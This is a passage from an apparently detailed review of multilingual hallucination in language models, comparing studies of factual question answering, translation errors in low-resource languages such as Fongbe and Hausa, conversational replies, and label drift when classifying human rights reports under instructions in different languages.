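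Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models wrote shorter answers in languages they handled less well. Longer answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but answer length barely correlated with the hallucination rate across languages (r = −0.05).

When the prompts were in the same language as the biographies and the facts were checked against English Wikipedia, the average English biography contained 82 facts, about 23 of them unsupported. The average biography in the low-resource group contained 34 facts, about 18 of them unsupported. The low-resource biographies therefore had fewer unsupported facts on average, but each fact was almost twice as likely to be unsupported.

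Answer length may still matter, because a model that knows little may write only a few safe generalities, as SeaLLM did, and so have a low hallucination rate. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured whether statements were correct, but not whether answers covered what the user needed. Some of the apparent equality between languages could therefore come from less informative answers, though the researchers did not test this.

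The 30-language study used different questions in each language, so it could not separate the effect of the language from the difficulty of the questions. Sindhi questions might have been easier than Hebrew ones. The study also required long articles without quality warnings, which may have favoured well-documented subjects in small Wikipedias.

Studies that use parallel questions or subjects avoid this problem and still find gaps between languages. Chataigner and colleagues found a gap using the same 485 people as subjects across languages, and Datta and colleagues found accuracy losses on the same factual questions in five languages. *SWORD* (2026) took 500 facts, made one true statement and four false ones from each, and asked models to judge them in eight languages. Accuracy differed between languages, and for two of the models the gaps came entirely from wrong judgements rather than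 "unsure" replies.

Parallel questions are also biased. Most of the people in the biography study were American or English-speaking, so English had an advantage in the training data. A test built from local articles is closer to what a language's speakers are likely to ask about, but it measures something different from a parallel test. The choice of questions cannot fully explain the conflicting results, since Thoresen and Smart also took passages from each language's Wikipedia and still found higher rates in Icelandic.

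Some tests supply a passage, while others require the model to answer from memory. A model given an Icelandic passage has to understand it but can copy the answer without knowing the fact, whereas a model answering from memory can fail even if its Icelandic is excellent. There is no reason to expect the two abilities to decline equally as resources fall. But Chataigner and colleagues found a strong trend when testing memory, which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also tested. This difference may therefore contribute to the conflict without accounting for most of it.

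The gap between Hebrew and Sindhi, the two extremes of the 30-language study, depends heavily on the correction for missed hallucinations. The detector found only a third of the hallucinated tokens in the Hebrew test, so the correction formula multiplied the Hebrew detections by about 2.5.

| Language | Precision | Recall | Precision ÷ recall | Published rate | Approximate rate before correction |
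|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 82.75% | 32.97% | 2.51 | 16.81% | 6.7% |
| Sindhi | 82.00% | 69.38% | 1.18 | 5.83% | 4.9% |

The last column is the published rate divided by the multiplier. Before correction, the two languages differ by about 2 points instead of 11. The correction may be right, since a detector that misses most hallucinations needs a large adjustment, but a modest error in the recall estimate would greatly change Hebrew's corrected rate.

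The choice of labels can also reverse a comparison between languages. For Llama 3 8B, precision and recall from GPT-4's labels give a hallucination rate of 9.2% in Arabic and 11.5% in German, while those from human labels give 10.2% in Arabic and 8.7% in German. Errors of this size could hide a moderate relation between hallucination and a language's resources.

Thoresen and Smart did not correct for errors by their hallucination detector, and they report its accuracy only in Danish and German. False positives could account for much of the Icelandic gap in the larger models, but they are less likely to explain the result for Qwen3-0.6B. If every token flagged in Cogito-Llama-70B's Icelandic answers were a false positive, the false-positive rate would be 15%. At the same rate, about a quarter of the tokens in Qwen3-0.6B's Icelandic answers would still be hallucinated, compared with a measured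 3% in English.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues originally wanted to cover more languages, but GPT-4 and Gemini wrote too poorly in languages such as Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil to produce the test data. The study therefore omits some of the languages in which models would be expected to be least reliable, and a weak correlation among the remaining 30 is little evidence about those languages.

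Detector error and differences between the questions asked in each language seem the most important of these explanations. The lack of correlation in the 30-language study is good evidence that a language's word count does not by itself predict the measured hallucination rate, but much weaker evidence that models are equally reliable in all languages. A better test would ask the same models the same mix of global and local questions in each language and have fluent speakers check the answers, counting omissions and refusals separately from errors.

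### Current frontier models

Most of the models in these studies are small or old. For the newest Claude models, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge in 42 languages. Its table covers 15 of those languages and gives each score as a percentage of the same model's English score. All the tests were zero-shot, with the models reasoning at the highest effort setting.

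| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

For the strongest model, the gap between English and Yoruba has almost closed on this test. It remains substantial for Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the four, so a service that uses a cheaper model may be considerably less reliable in Yoruba. Each score excludes questions that safety filters blocked or the model left unanswered, which were at most 1.7% of the total. That is slightly more than Fable 5.2's gap between the two languages, so small differences in this table mean little.

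Relative scores can also make an increase in errors look smaller than it is. If a model scored 95% in English, a relative score of 98.5% would mean 93.6% in Yoruba. Its error rate would rise from 5% to 6.4%, an increase of more than a quarter. With an English score of 90% and a relative score of 87%, errors would more than double, from 10% to 21.7%.

Averages across languages are even less sensitive to a drop in one language. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives an average accuracy of 94.0% over all 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa. A 10-point drop in one language would lower that average by only about a quarter of a point. The same model averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, so the high scores are less likely to depend entirely on translated Western material.

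Two years earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported accuracy gaps between English and five African languages on translated versions of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. GPT-4o scored 94.8% in English, 86.5% in Swahili, 71.4% in Amharic and 65.8% in Yoruba. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1% in Amharic, well below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four options, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer.

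OpenAI tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, on a professionally translated version of MMLU in 13 languages. MultiLingual's *GPT-5* reports that the reasoning version scored marginally higher than the earlier o3 model in Swahili and Yoruba, but slightly lower in several European languages. The version without extended reasoning scored slightly lower than o3 in all 13. Anthropic's tests were different, so the scores cannot be used to rank the two companies' models, but they suggest that the gap in Yoruba has narrowed greatly since GPT-4o.

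These multiple-choice scores do not measure how often a model hallucinates, because the right answer is among the options and a model may recognise a fact that it could not produce unaided. In the Armenian test, Gemini 2.5 had the best multiple-choice accuracy but the highest measured hallucination rate when it answered without options, although the automatic classifier makes that comparison uncertain. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that errors on INCLUDE, another multilingual multiple-choice test, came mainly from missing or wrong facts rather than from misunderstanding the question. A model's score on such tests can therefore rise because it has more general knowledge, even if it writes the language no better.

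Accuracy also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly is more accurate than one that answers 60 correctly, 10 wrongly and declines 30, but it makes three times as many false statements. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, gave both more correct and more incorrect answers than Mythos 5 on factual questions, because it declined less often. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but 15th on a measure of how often models decline instead of answering wrongly.

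## Controlled tests of translation and conversation

Translation tests avoid some of the problems that make question-answering studies hard to compare, because researchers can give a model the same sentences in every language and check its output against the source text. Older translation systems hallucinated far more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Newer models very rarely hallucinate when translating into widely written languages, but they still produce unusable text in languages such as Fongbe. The evidence on conversation is weaker because a conversation has no single correct reply.

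### Kinds of translation error

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) defines a hallucination as content completely unrelated to the input, and an omission as source content missing from the translation. To separate hallucinations from ordinary mistranslations, annotators asked whether each wrong word shared a category of meaning with a source word, was semantically connected to it, or could plausibly have resulted from it. They counted a word as hallucinated only if all three answers were no, so "Tuesday" for "Monday" is a mistranslation.

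At the other extreme, a system translated a German fragment about verified documents as "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying". Researchers call such output detached from the source, a term that describes the text and not the model's computations. As *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) acknowledges, professional translators can tell that a translation is unrelated to its source, but not whether the model ignored the source while producing it.

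Models that follow instructions can also fail to carry out the task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, a study from Alibaba and Tianjin University, count four kinds of hallucination:

- Added content. A model translating "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" into Chinese added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.
- Repetition, where the model gets stuck on a word or phrase.
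- Untranslated content, where the model copies or paraphrases the text in the source language.
- The wrong target language, such as Chinese when the user asked for Japanese.

These definitions lead to different counts. If a model answered every request for Japanese in Chinese, Wu and colleagues would report a hallucination rate of 100%, while Dale and colleagues would discard the translations as incomprehensible. Dale and colleagues also label omissions separately, and the four kinds do not include them.

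Some added words are unavoidable. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, point out that colloquial Sinhala often leaves out the subject of a sentence. English grammar requires one, so a translator has to supply a "he" or "they" that the source does not contain.

### Rates in older translation systems

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) measured hallucination in M2M-100, a family of systems trained only to translate, and in SMaLL100, a small model derived from it. The tests used Wikipedia sentences and covered translation into and out of English for 32 languages. One automatic detector flagged translations that depended unusually little on the source, and another flagged repeated phrases. The table shows the average share of translations that were hallucinated.

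| Model | Parameters | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M small | 418 million | 15.20% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 11.22% | 0.034% | 0.000% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.35% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

The gap between low- and high-resource languages is much larger than in any of the question-answering studies, but a few very bad cases raise the low-resource averages. For the three M2M models, the median rate in low-resource directions was only 1.4% to 2.9%.

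SMaLL100 was distilled from the largest M2M model but hallucinated about a fifth as often in low-resource directions. Its developers trained it on the same number of sentence pairs for every direction so that widely written languages would not dominate. They also changed the model's architecture, so the balanced data may not be the only reason it hallucinated less. The lower hallucination rate did not necessarily mean better translations.

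All four models hallucinated more when translating out of English than into it. For the smallest M2M model, the rates were 6.2% out of English and 1.8% into it. Dale and colleagues found the same pattern for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, but the opposite for high-resource languages. They had picked many suspicious translations for their annotators, so the percentages in their dataset do not estimate how often NLLB-200 hallucinates.

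More than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations contained toxic language, and Guerreiro and colleagues traced some toxic hallucinations to exact matches among the translations in the web text used for training. Switching to another M2M model often failed to remove detached hallucinations, probably because the models were all trained on the same text.

Guerreiro and colleagues also tested ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) by adding small errors, such as misspellings, to the source sentences. It hallucinated in 0.06% of cases in low-resource languages and 0.18% in mid-resource ones. The test used only sentences that every model had translated tolerably before the errors were added, so the lower rate does not show that ChatGPT was safer in low-resource languages. ChatGPT also failed in different ways, by writing in the wrong language, adding text or declining the task, in one case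 on the grounds that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. Asking again usually produced a proper translation.

### Alibaba's collection of hard cases

By 2025, leading language models had hallucination rates close to zero on the older test sets, including HalOmi. Wu and colleagues therefore built a harder one, HalloMTBench, which they published in October 2025:

1. They sampled 370,000 English texts for each of 11 target languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese.
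2. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max translated all 4.07 million texts, producing about 16 million translations.
3. Three other models judged every translation. If at least two of them saw a hallucination, it became a candidate.
4. Five professional linguists checked the candidates and confirmed 5,435 hallucinations.

Seventeen models then translated the source texts of those 5,435 cases zero-shot, and the three judges assessed the translations. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, at 33.2% of translations, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (33.5%) and GPT-4o (33.6%). The paper gives the range as about 33% to nearly 58%, but the highest rate it reports is 84.0%, for ByteDance's Seed-X-PPO-7B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were also two of the three judges, which may have lowered their measured rates.

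These rates are high because every text in the test had already caused at least one model to hallucinate. The original search found 5,435 confirmed hallucinations in about 16 million translations, or roughly one in 3,000. GPT-4o-mini's rate of 33.2% on the test amounts to about 1,800 failures. Because GPT-4o-mini was one of the four models in the search, the test should include most of its failures that the judges could detect. Dividing 1,800 by all 4.07 million texts in the search gives a rate of about 0.04%, a far better estimate for ordinary text. For a model that was not in the search, the same calculation gives only a minimum, since it may also fail on texts that those four models translated correctly.

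All 11 target languages have plenty of text, so the benchmark does not measure hallucination in low-resource languages. It does show that the amount of text is not the only influence, since Portuguese accounted for 1,025 of the hallucinations and Chinese for only 51, although the models translated equally many texts into each. When models translated into the wrong language, it tended to be a similar one, such as Spanish instead of Portuguese or Chinese instead of Japanese. The kind of error also varied by model. Of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations, 69% were in the wrong language, while 69% of Qwen3-Max's were added content.

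*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives researchers much more material for studying such errors. It contains 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked any hallucinated passages. Chatterjee and two other researchers had earlier proposed a way to reduce hallucinated translations, as Slator's *How Apple Wants to Fix Hallucinations in AI Translation* reports.

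### Newer systems in languages with less text

Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested newer models on a much wider range of 36 languages, each paired with English. In May and June 2026, they gave 2,100 sentences, most of them about the pandemic, to Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

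When asked for Kurmanji, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote every translation in Sorani, another variety of Kurdish. Only Google and the two GPT-5.4 models could translate into Dinka, Nigerian Fulfulde or Kanuri, and even their translations may not have been accurate. Bansal and colleagues counted an output as a failure only if it was blank, repetitive, in the wrong language or a refusal, so a fluent but made-up translation would have passed.

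Bansal and colleagues also used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 according to how many of its word sequences appear in a human reference translation, and treated 30 as the minimum for usable text. Some systems scored below 5 when translating into languages such as Dinka. The researchers take these scores as a sign that the language models were hallucinating. That is plausible, but a low BLEU score alone doesn't show whether a sentence was invented or garbled.

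As with the older systems, translation into English was usually better than translation out of it. Google's dedicated translation service had the highest scores for most languages, including most low-resource ones, although GPT-5.4 scored highest for translation into Burmese and Kinyarwanda. The test used small, inexpensive versions of Gemini and Claude, so the strongest versions might have done better.

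The choice of system may matter greatly within a single language too. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran a hallucination detector on eight systems translating Sinhala into English, and it flagged some systems' translations about ten times as often as others'. The detector uses the source text, since its performance fell to chance when they shuffled the Sinhala sentences. But its flag rates are not hallucination rates, because they had trained it on artificial errors and it can flag harmless paraphrases such as "stated" for "said".

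### Hausa and Fongbe

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compared Fongbe with Hausa, a better-resourced West African language with about 58 million speakers. Three commercial models and the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B translated up to 10,000 English sentences into each language. Three speakers of each language then used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the commercial models' translations of 50 sentences.

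| Model | Hausa BLEU | Hausa human rating | Fongbe BLEU | Fongbe human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 14.50 | 4.46 | 1.29 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.91 | 4.19 | 2.51 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.52 | 3.37 | 4.66 | 2.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.23 | not rated | 0.68 | not rated |

The Hausa translations were acceptable or good, while the Fongbe ones were close to useless. Gemini was clearly the best model for Fongbe but the worst of the three commercial models for Hausa, so a model's results in one low-resource language don't reliably predict its results in another.

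The public collections that supplied the test sentences contain about 992,000 English–Hausa pairs and 915,000 English–Fongbe pairs, so the number of translated sentences available does not explain the difference. But many of the Fongbe pairs are bad. In a sample of 50, about a third were religious, one supposed Fongbe sentence was Chinese in Latin letters, and another consisted of corrupted characters. Bad references lower the Fongbe BLEU scores, since even a perfect translation cannot match them. The gap is also large in the human ratings, although the Fongbe raters described themselves as less confident readers than the Hausa raters did.

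Adjovi and colleagues did not count hallucinations or sort the failures into types, but speakers rated meaning and fluency separately, which gives some indication of what went wrong. In Fongbe, both were poor. Gemini scored 2.19 for meaning and 2.27 for fluency, and the other two models scored between 1.02 and 1.11 on both. Most of this output was therefore too disfluent to count as hallucination, which is fluent but false text. A Fongbe reader would probably notice that something was wrong, but an English-speaking health worker would not notice before sending the message.

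### Automatic scores for Hausa and Fongbe

The Hausa speakers preferred GPT-4o mini, but BLEU ranked Claude Sonnet 4 first. Adjovi and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.5 between BLEU and human ratings for Hausa and a perfect 1.0 for Fongbe, and they conclude that the reliability of automatic scores depends on the language. The rankings they give to explain these figures do not support that contrast. For three models, the correlation is

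ρ = 1 − Σd² / 4

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. In Fongbe, the speakers put GPT-4o mini second and Claude third, while BLEU put them the other way round. That makes Σd² equal to 2 and the correlation 0.5, the same as for Hausa. In any case, the two models' human ratings in Fongbe differed by only 0.02 points, so their order means very little.

The evidence against two newer metrics, COMET and BERTScore, is stronger. Both compare meanings using XLM-RoBERTa, a language model whose training data included Hausa but not Fongbe. COMET ranked Qwen2.5-7B first in Fongbe, although that model had by far the lowest BLEU score. In both Hausa and Fongbe, XLM-RoBERTa represented different texts almost identically, with an average similarity above 0.99, compared with a normal range of about 0.5 to 0.7. BERTScore therefore had little basis for telling a good translation from a bad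 one.

Adjovi and colleagues recommend chrF++, which compares short sequences of characters as well as words and so penalises different word endings less than BLEU does. But on 2,500 Hausa sentences, chrF++ ranked GPT-4o mini last of the three commercial models, although the speakers preferred it. They also recommend using at least 2,500 sentences, partly because Claude's BLEU score in Hausa was only 2.84 in a sample of 1,000. They attribute the low score to chance, but a drop that large looks more like a technical fault. Their advice to include human ratings has better support than their choice of metric.

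### Conversations in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin

In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to translate English dialogues from BlendedSkillTalk and DailyDialog into Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin. They checked the translations by hand, then had six models reply to them. Mandarin is one of the best-resourced languages in the world, and Hindi and Farsi have far more text than Fongbe, although the title describes all three as low-resource.

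The researchers measured how many words a reply shared with a reference reply (ROUGE-L), whether a classifier judged it factually consistent (FactCC), and how well it agreed in meaning with the reference (the NLI score). They did not calculate a hallucination rate. The table gives the NLI scores out of 100, where higher is better, with BlendedSkillTalk first and DailyDialog in brackets.

| Model | Hindi | Farsi | Mandarin |
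|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 42 (55) | 18 (30) | 81 (27) |
| GPT-4o | 29 (8) | 20 (6) | 89 (94) |
| Llama 3.1 | 32 (13) | 14 (13) | 95 (96) |
| Gemma 2 | 35 (23) | 38 (78) | 87 (83) |
| Qwen3 | 32 (44) | 24 (41) | 81 (74) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 (49) | 25 (51) | 86 (77) |

Mandarin had the highest score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and came last in the other, GPT-3.5 on DailyDialog. Das and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate much less in Mandarin, and they attribute this to its larger supply of training text. The FactCC scores differed much less, staying above 89 for every model in every language. The model versions are also uncertain, because the paper gives DeepSeek-R1 both 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters and mentions Gemini 2.0 instead of Gemma 2 when describing the settings.

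A more basic problem is that a good reply can differ from the reference. Word overlap was below 4 out of 100 for every model and language, so the models' replies nearly always differed from what the original speaker said. A low NLI score may therefore mean only that the reply took the conversation in another direction.

Das and colleagues divide the errors into partial and full hallucinations, and report that native speakers found both kinds in Hindi and Farsi but mostly partial ones in Mandarin. They give no counts, and they use the term "hallucination" loosely. In a Hindi conversation about the ages of someone's children, GPT-3.5 replied that it would be happy to help answer the question, which is irrelevant but not false. In another, GPT-4o said that as an AI it had no personal taste in clothes, which is true, but the researchers marked it as a hallucination. In Mandarin, by contrast,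 GPT-4o falsely claimed to eat fruit, vegetables and lean protein. The study is reasonable evidence that replies in Hindi and Farsi were less like those of a human speaker, but it cannot show how often the models invented facts.

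## Controlled tests of classification and label drift

Classification is easier to score than conversation because each text usually has one correct label. Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change only the language of the instruction. When they did this with reports of human rights violations, two small open-weight models were almost useless when instructed in Lingala or Burmese. Most of the commercial models they tested stayed fairly accurate, although their labels shifted too. There is only weak evidence that this stability comes from better training rather than greater size.

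### Four kinds of labelling failure

A model can lose accuracy through label drift, when its answer changes with the instruction, or through out-of-label output, when it returns something other than a permitted label. Two other faults can also lower its score:

- Collapse onto one class. The model answers "Yes" to nearly everything.
- A shift in a label's meaning. The translated label covers slightly different cases from the original. If a translator renders "abusive" with a word that mainly means physical abuse, a model that follows the instruction faithfully will apply it to fewer insults.

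A shift in meaning is a fault in the prompt rather than the model, but it looks the same as label drift in the results. A model that has collapsed into always giving the same answer can also appear moderately competent. If "Yes" is correct for half the posts in a test, a model that always answers "Yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

### Human rights reports under eight instruction languages

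In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) tested whether humanitarian organisations could use free open-weight models instead of paid ones to find reports of human rights violations. They used two sets of 1,000 texts, half of them positive. One set contained Russian and Ukrainian Telegram posts about the war in Ukraine. The other contained English news reports, in which the positive cases described attacks on human rights defenders. Six models labelled the Telegram posts with instructions in six languages and the news reports with instructions in seven, producing 78,000 labels in total. Lingala and Burmese instructions were used for both sets.

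The prompt for the Telegram posts listed kinds of violation, such as killing civilians, and included three labelled posts as examples. It excluded the destruction of military objects and instructed the model to answer only "Yes" or "No". Native speakers checked the translations, so a shift in the label's meaning is less likely here, though the researchers accept that small differences in phrasing may remain.

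| Model | Average F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across languages | Calibration Deviation | Languages with significant drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.800 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.776 | 0.016 | 0.144 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.773 | 0.028 | 0.064 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.687 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.663 | 0.055 | 0.391 | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.564 | 0.147 | 0.421 | 100% |

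With instructions in Lingala and Burmese, Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 of 0.83, Gemini 0.80 and DeepSeek-V3 0.78. Llama and Mistral fell below 0.60, and their false-positive rates rose above 0.8, meaning they wrongly flagged more than 80% of harmless posts. Both answered "Yes" almost every time and scored worse than a model that always answered "Yes" would.

The four commercial models all labelled 343 of the 1,000 Telegram posts correctly under every instruction language. Llama and Mistral both did so for only 53 posts, even though two models had to be correct rather than four. Nemkova and colleagues treat these counts as evidence of stability across languages, but the counts also reflect disagreement between models. If Claude labels a post correctly in every language and GPT-4.1 mini labels it wrongly in every language, the count excludes that post even though neither model's label changed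 between languages.

Some posts were misclassified by every model in a group, regardless of the instruction language. One said that a missile strike had also hit the Zaporizhzhia region, without mentioning casualties. Others were sarcastic or discussed violations in the abstract. Translating the instruction is unlikely to help with such posts.

### How to read the stability scores

Calibration Deviation is the average gap between a model's false-positive rate (FPR) and its false-negative rate (FNR) over *L* instruction languages:

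CD = (1/L) × Σ |FPR − FNR|

Suppose a model has a false-positive rate of 0.10 and a false-negative rate of 0.30 in one language, and rates of 0.80 and 0.10 in another. The gaps between the two rates are 0.20 and 0.70, which average to a Calibration Deviation of 0.45. The second language accounts for most of it because the model outputs "Yes" far too often in that language.

A low value means that the two error rates are similar, but both could be high. For example, a model that labelled each post at random with equal probability would have both rates at 0.50 and a perfect score of 0. A high value doesn't prove drift, because a model with rates of 0.05 and 0.45 in every language would score 0.40 even if it never changed a label.

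The published Calibration Deviation values do not fit the formula. Nemkova and colleagues report a false-positive rate (FPR) of about 0.04 and a false-negative rate (FNR) of about 0.45 for GPT-4.1 mini, which implies a deviation of about 0.41, but their table lists 0.033. Gemini's published value of 0.021 is also too low. When half the texts are positive, the share of "Yes" answers differs from one half by (FPR − FNR)/2. Gemini's share was about 0.11 below one half, so its error rates must have differed by about 0.22, ten times the published figure.

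The researchers also describe the measure as dispersion across languages, so the table may show how much the error rates varied between languages. That would measure drift better and would fit the F1 scores, which also varied least for Gemini and most for Llama and Mistral. However, 0.021 cannot be the average gap between Gemini's error rates in different languages.

The last column of the table comes from McNemar's test, which compares the labels under each instruction language with those under English. If *b* posts change from "Yes" to "No" and *c* posts change from "No" to "Yes", the test statistic is

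χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 30 posts change to "No" and 10 change to "Yes", the statistic is 10, which is significant although only 40 labels have changed. If 100 posts change in each direction, the statistic is 0, although 200 labels have changed. The test therefore detects a net shift towards one answer and can miss large drift when changes in opposite directions cancel out. The share of posts that keep the same label in every language would be more informative. The paper defines this measure but gives no value for any single model.

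### Alignment or size

Nemkova and colleagues conclude that a model's stability depends on alignment, not scale. They use "alignment" to mean further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, especially in several languages. Their experiment cannot support this conclusion, because all six models had been instruction-tuned, including Llama and Mistral. Those two are also probably the smallest, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, although the developers of the Claude, Gemini and GPT models have not published sizes. Open weights are not the problem in themselves, since DeepSeek-V3, which is also open-weight but far larger than Llama or Mistral, had an F1 nearly as high as Claude's.

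The significance tests don't separate aligned models from unaligned ones either. Claude Sonnet 4 drifted significantly in as many languages as Llama, and DeepSeek-V3 in as many as Mistral. The shifts in Claude and DeepSeek were much smaller, and the researchers reasonably call them negligible in practice. But even a small net shift could matter to someone counting violations across regions if it always went in the same direction.

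Comparisons within a model family are a fairer test of size. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023, later updated with newer models), a test collection for 64 African languages, tested several wordings of each prompt. Gemma 2 9B was more sensitive to wording than Gemma 2 27B and all the other models compared.

Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues (2026), in *The Brittle Compass*, found a similar pattern when classifying Slovak news about migration. When they removed the task description from the prompt but kept the worked examples, macro F1 fell by 1.4% for GPT-4o and 24.3% for GPT-4o mini. In the GPT-4.1 family, it fell by 1.4% for the full model, 6.3% for mini and 9.7% for nano.

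However, *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models with four levels of instruction and reports that greater scale did not guarantee better labels. The studies of Gemma and GPT models also varied the prompt's wording but not its language, and models in one family may differ in training as well as size. Size is a plausible cause of stability, but no study has isolated its effect. A proper test would compare several sizes of one model, each before and after the same multilingual instruction training.

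The labelled posts in the prompt may also have made all six models look more stable than they would be zero-shot, since examples show a model what a valid answer looks like. Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Fair Comparison without Translationese*, found that adding examples made models' outputs considerably more consistent between English and non-English instructions.

### Answers outside the permitted labels

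Models often add an explanation when the prompt asks for only a label. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) tested GPT-4 and three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters zero-shot on four tasks in eight languages. The outputs included explanations so often that the researchers added Instructor, a tool for controlling the structure of model output. Even then, all four models sometimes added explanations, and some of the open-weight models did so in up to 10% of outputs. Stricter software can block every token outside the permitted labels.

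The number and wording of the labels may also affect how often models give invalid outputs. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds*, tested older models, including Flan-T5 and T0, in English, French, German and Spanish. Fewer than 1% of outputs were invalid on tasks with two or three labels, compared with 13% on a task with five topics, such as "fashion accessories". The researchers attribute the difference to the larger number of labels and their more descriptive names.

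Published accuracy depends partly on what researchers do with these outputs. Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts, half of which belong to the most common class. It returns only a label for 900 posts, and 720 of those labels are right. It adds an explanation for the other 100, and 80 of those answers name the right label.

- Vajjala and Shimangaud counted every answer with an added explanation as an error, which would give an accuracy of 72%.
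- *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) searched the answer for labels and accepted it if exactly one appeared. If that were true of all 100 explanations, accuracy would be 80%.
- Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues replaced invalid outputs with the most common class, which would give about 77%.

The choice of scoring rule can create an apparent difference between languages. If the same model added explanations only under Burmese instructions, its accuracy under strict scoring would be 80% in English and 72% in Burmese, even though its judgements were equally good in both. Replacing invalid outputs with the most common class makes a model that often gives invalid answers appear to have collapsed onto that class.

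None of the languages in these experiments is low-resource in the sense that Lingala is. The 10% and 13% figures show that the fault is common enough to distort a comparison, but not how often it occurs in languages with little text.

### Instructions in English or in the language of the text

Earlier studies had found that English instructions worked better even when the text was in another language. Enomoto and colleagues suspected that translation partly explained this, since researchers usually wrote the instructions in English and then translated them. In one of their tests, machine translation into Japanese dropped a number from the instruction, and scores fell sharply.

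To make the comparison fairer, they defined by hand what each instruction had to contain. GPT-4 then wrote the instruction separately in each language, and native speakers corrected it. Three open-weight models classified reviews as positive or negative in German, Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, though the NeMo model was not tested in Indonesian. The labels were either the English words "good" and "bad" or their equivalents in the review's language. The table gives average macro F1 out of 100 in a zero-shot setting.

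| Labels | Instruction | Suzume 8B (based on Llama 3) | Qwen2 7B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 87.7 | 90.6 | 89.2 |
| English | Language of the review | 77.6 | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Translated | English | 66.7 | 86.5 | 65.3 |
| Translated | Language of the review | 70.1 | 89.5 | 65.5 |

Models generally did better when the instruction and the labels were in the same language, but the language of the labels had a larger effect than the language of the instruction. With English instructions, translating the labels lowered Suzume's score by 21 points, Qwen2's by 4 and Mistral NeMo's by 24. The translated words may have had slightly different meanings, or the models may have returned them less reliably, but the scores are not enough to tell which.

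The effect of a poorly translated instruction can also be mistaken for an effect of language. Qwen2's score fell from 89.5 to 81.6 with machine-translated instructions and the translated labels. Testing only this version would have suggested that Qwen2 handled English instructions much better, but the carefully translated version shows the opposite.

Models did follow English instructions more closely. In a reading test, they had to copy the answer from a passage without changing it. When the instructions were in the passage's language, 47% to 61% of answers contained wording that was not in the passage, compared with 27% to 46% when the instructions were in English. This fault is similar to out-of-label output, so English may be the safer choice when the format of the answer matters. But the same models were better at finding a simpler synonym for a word when the instructions were in the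 language of the text.

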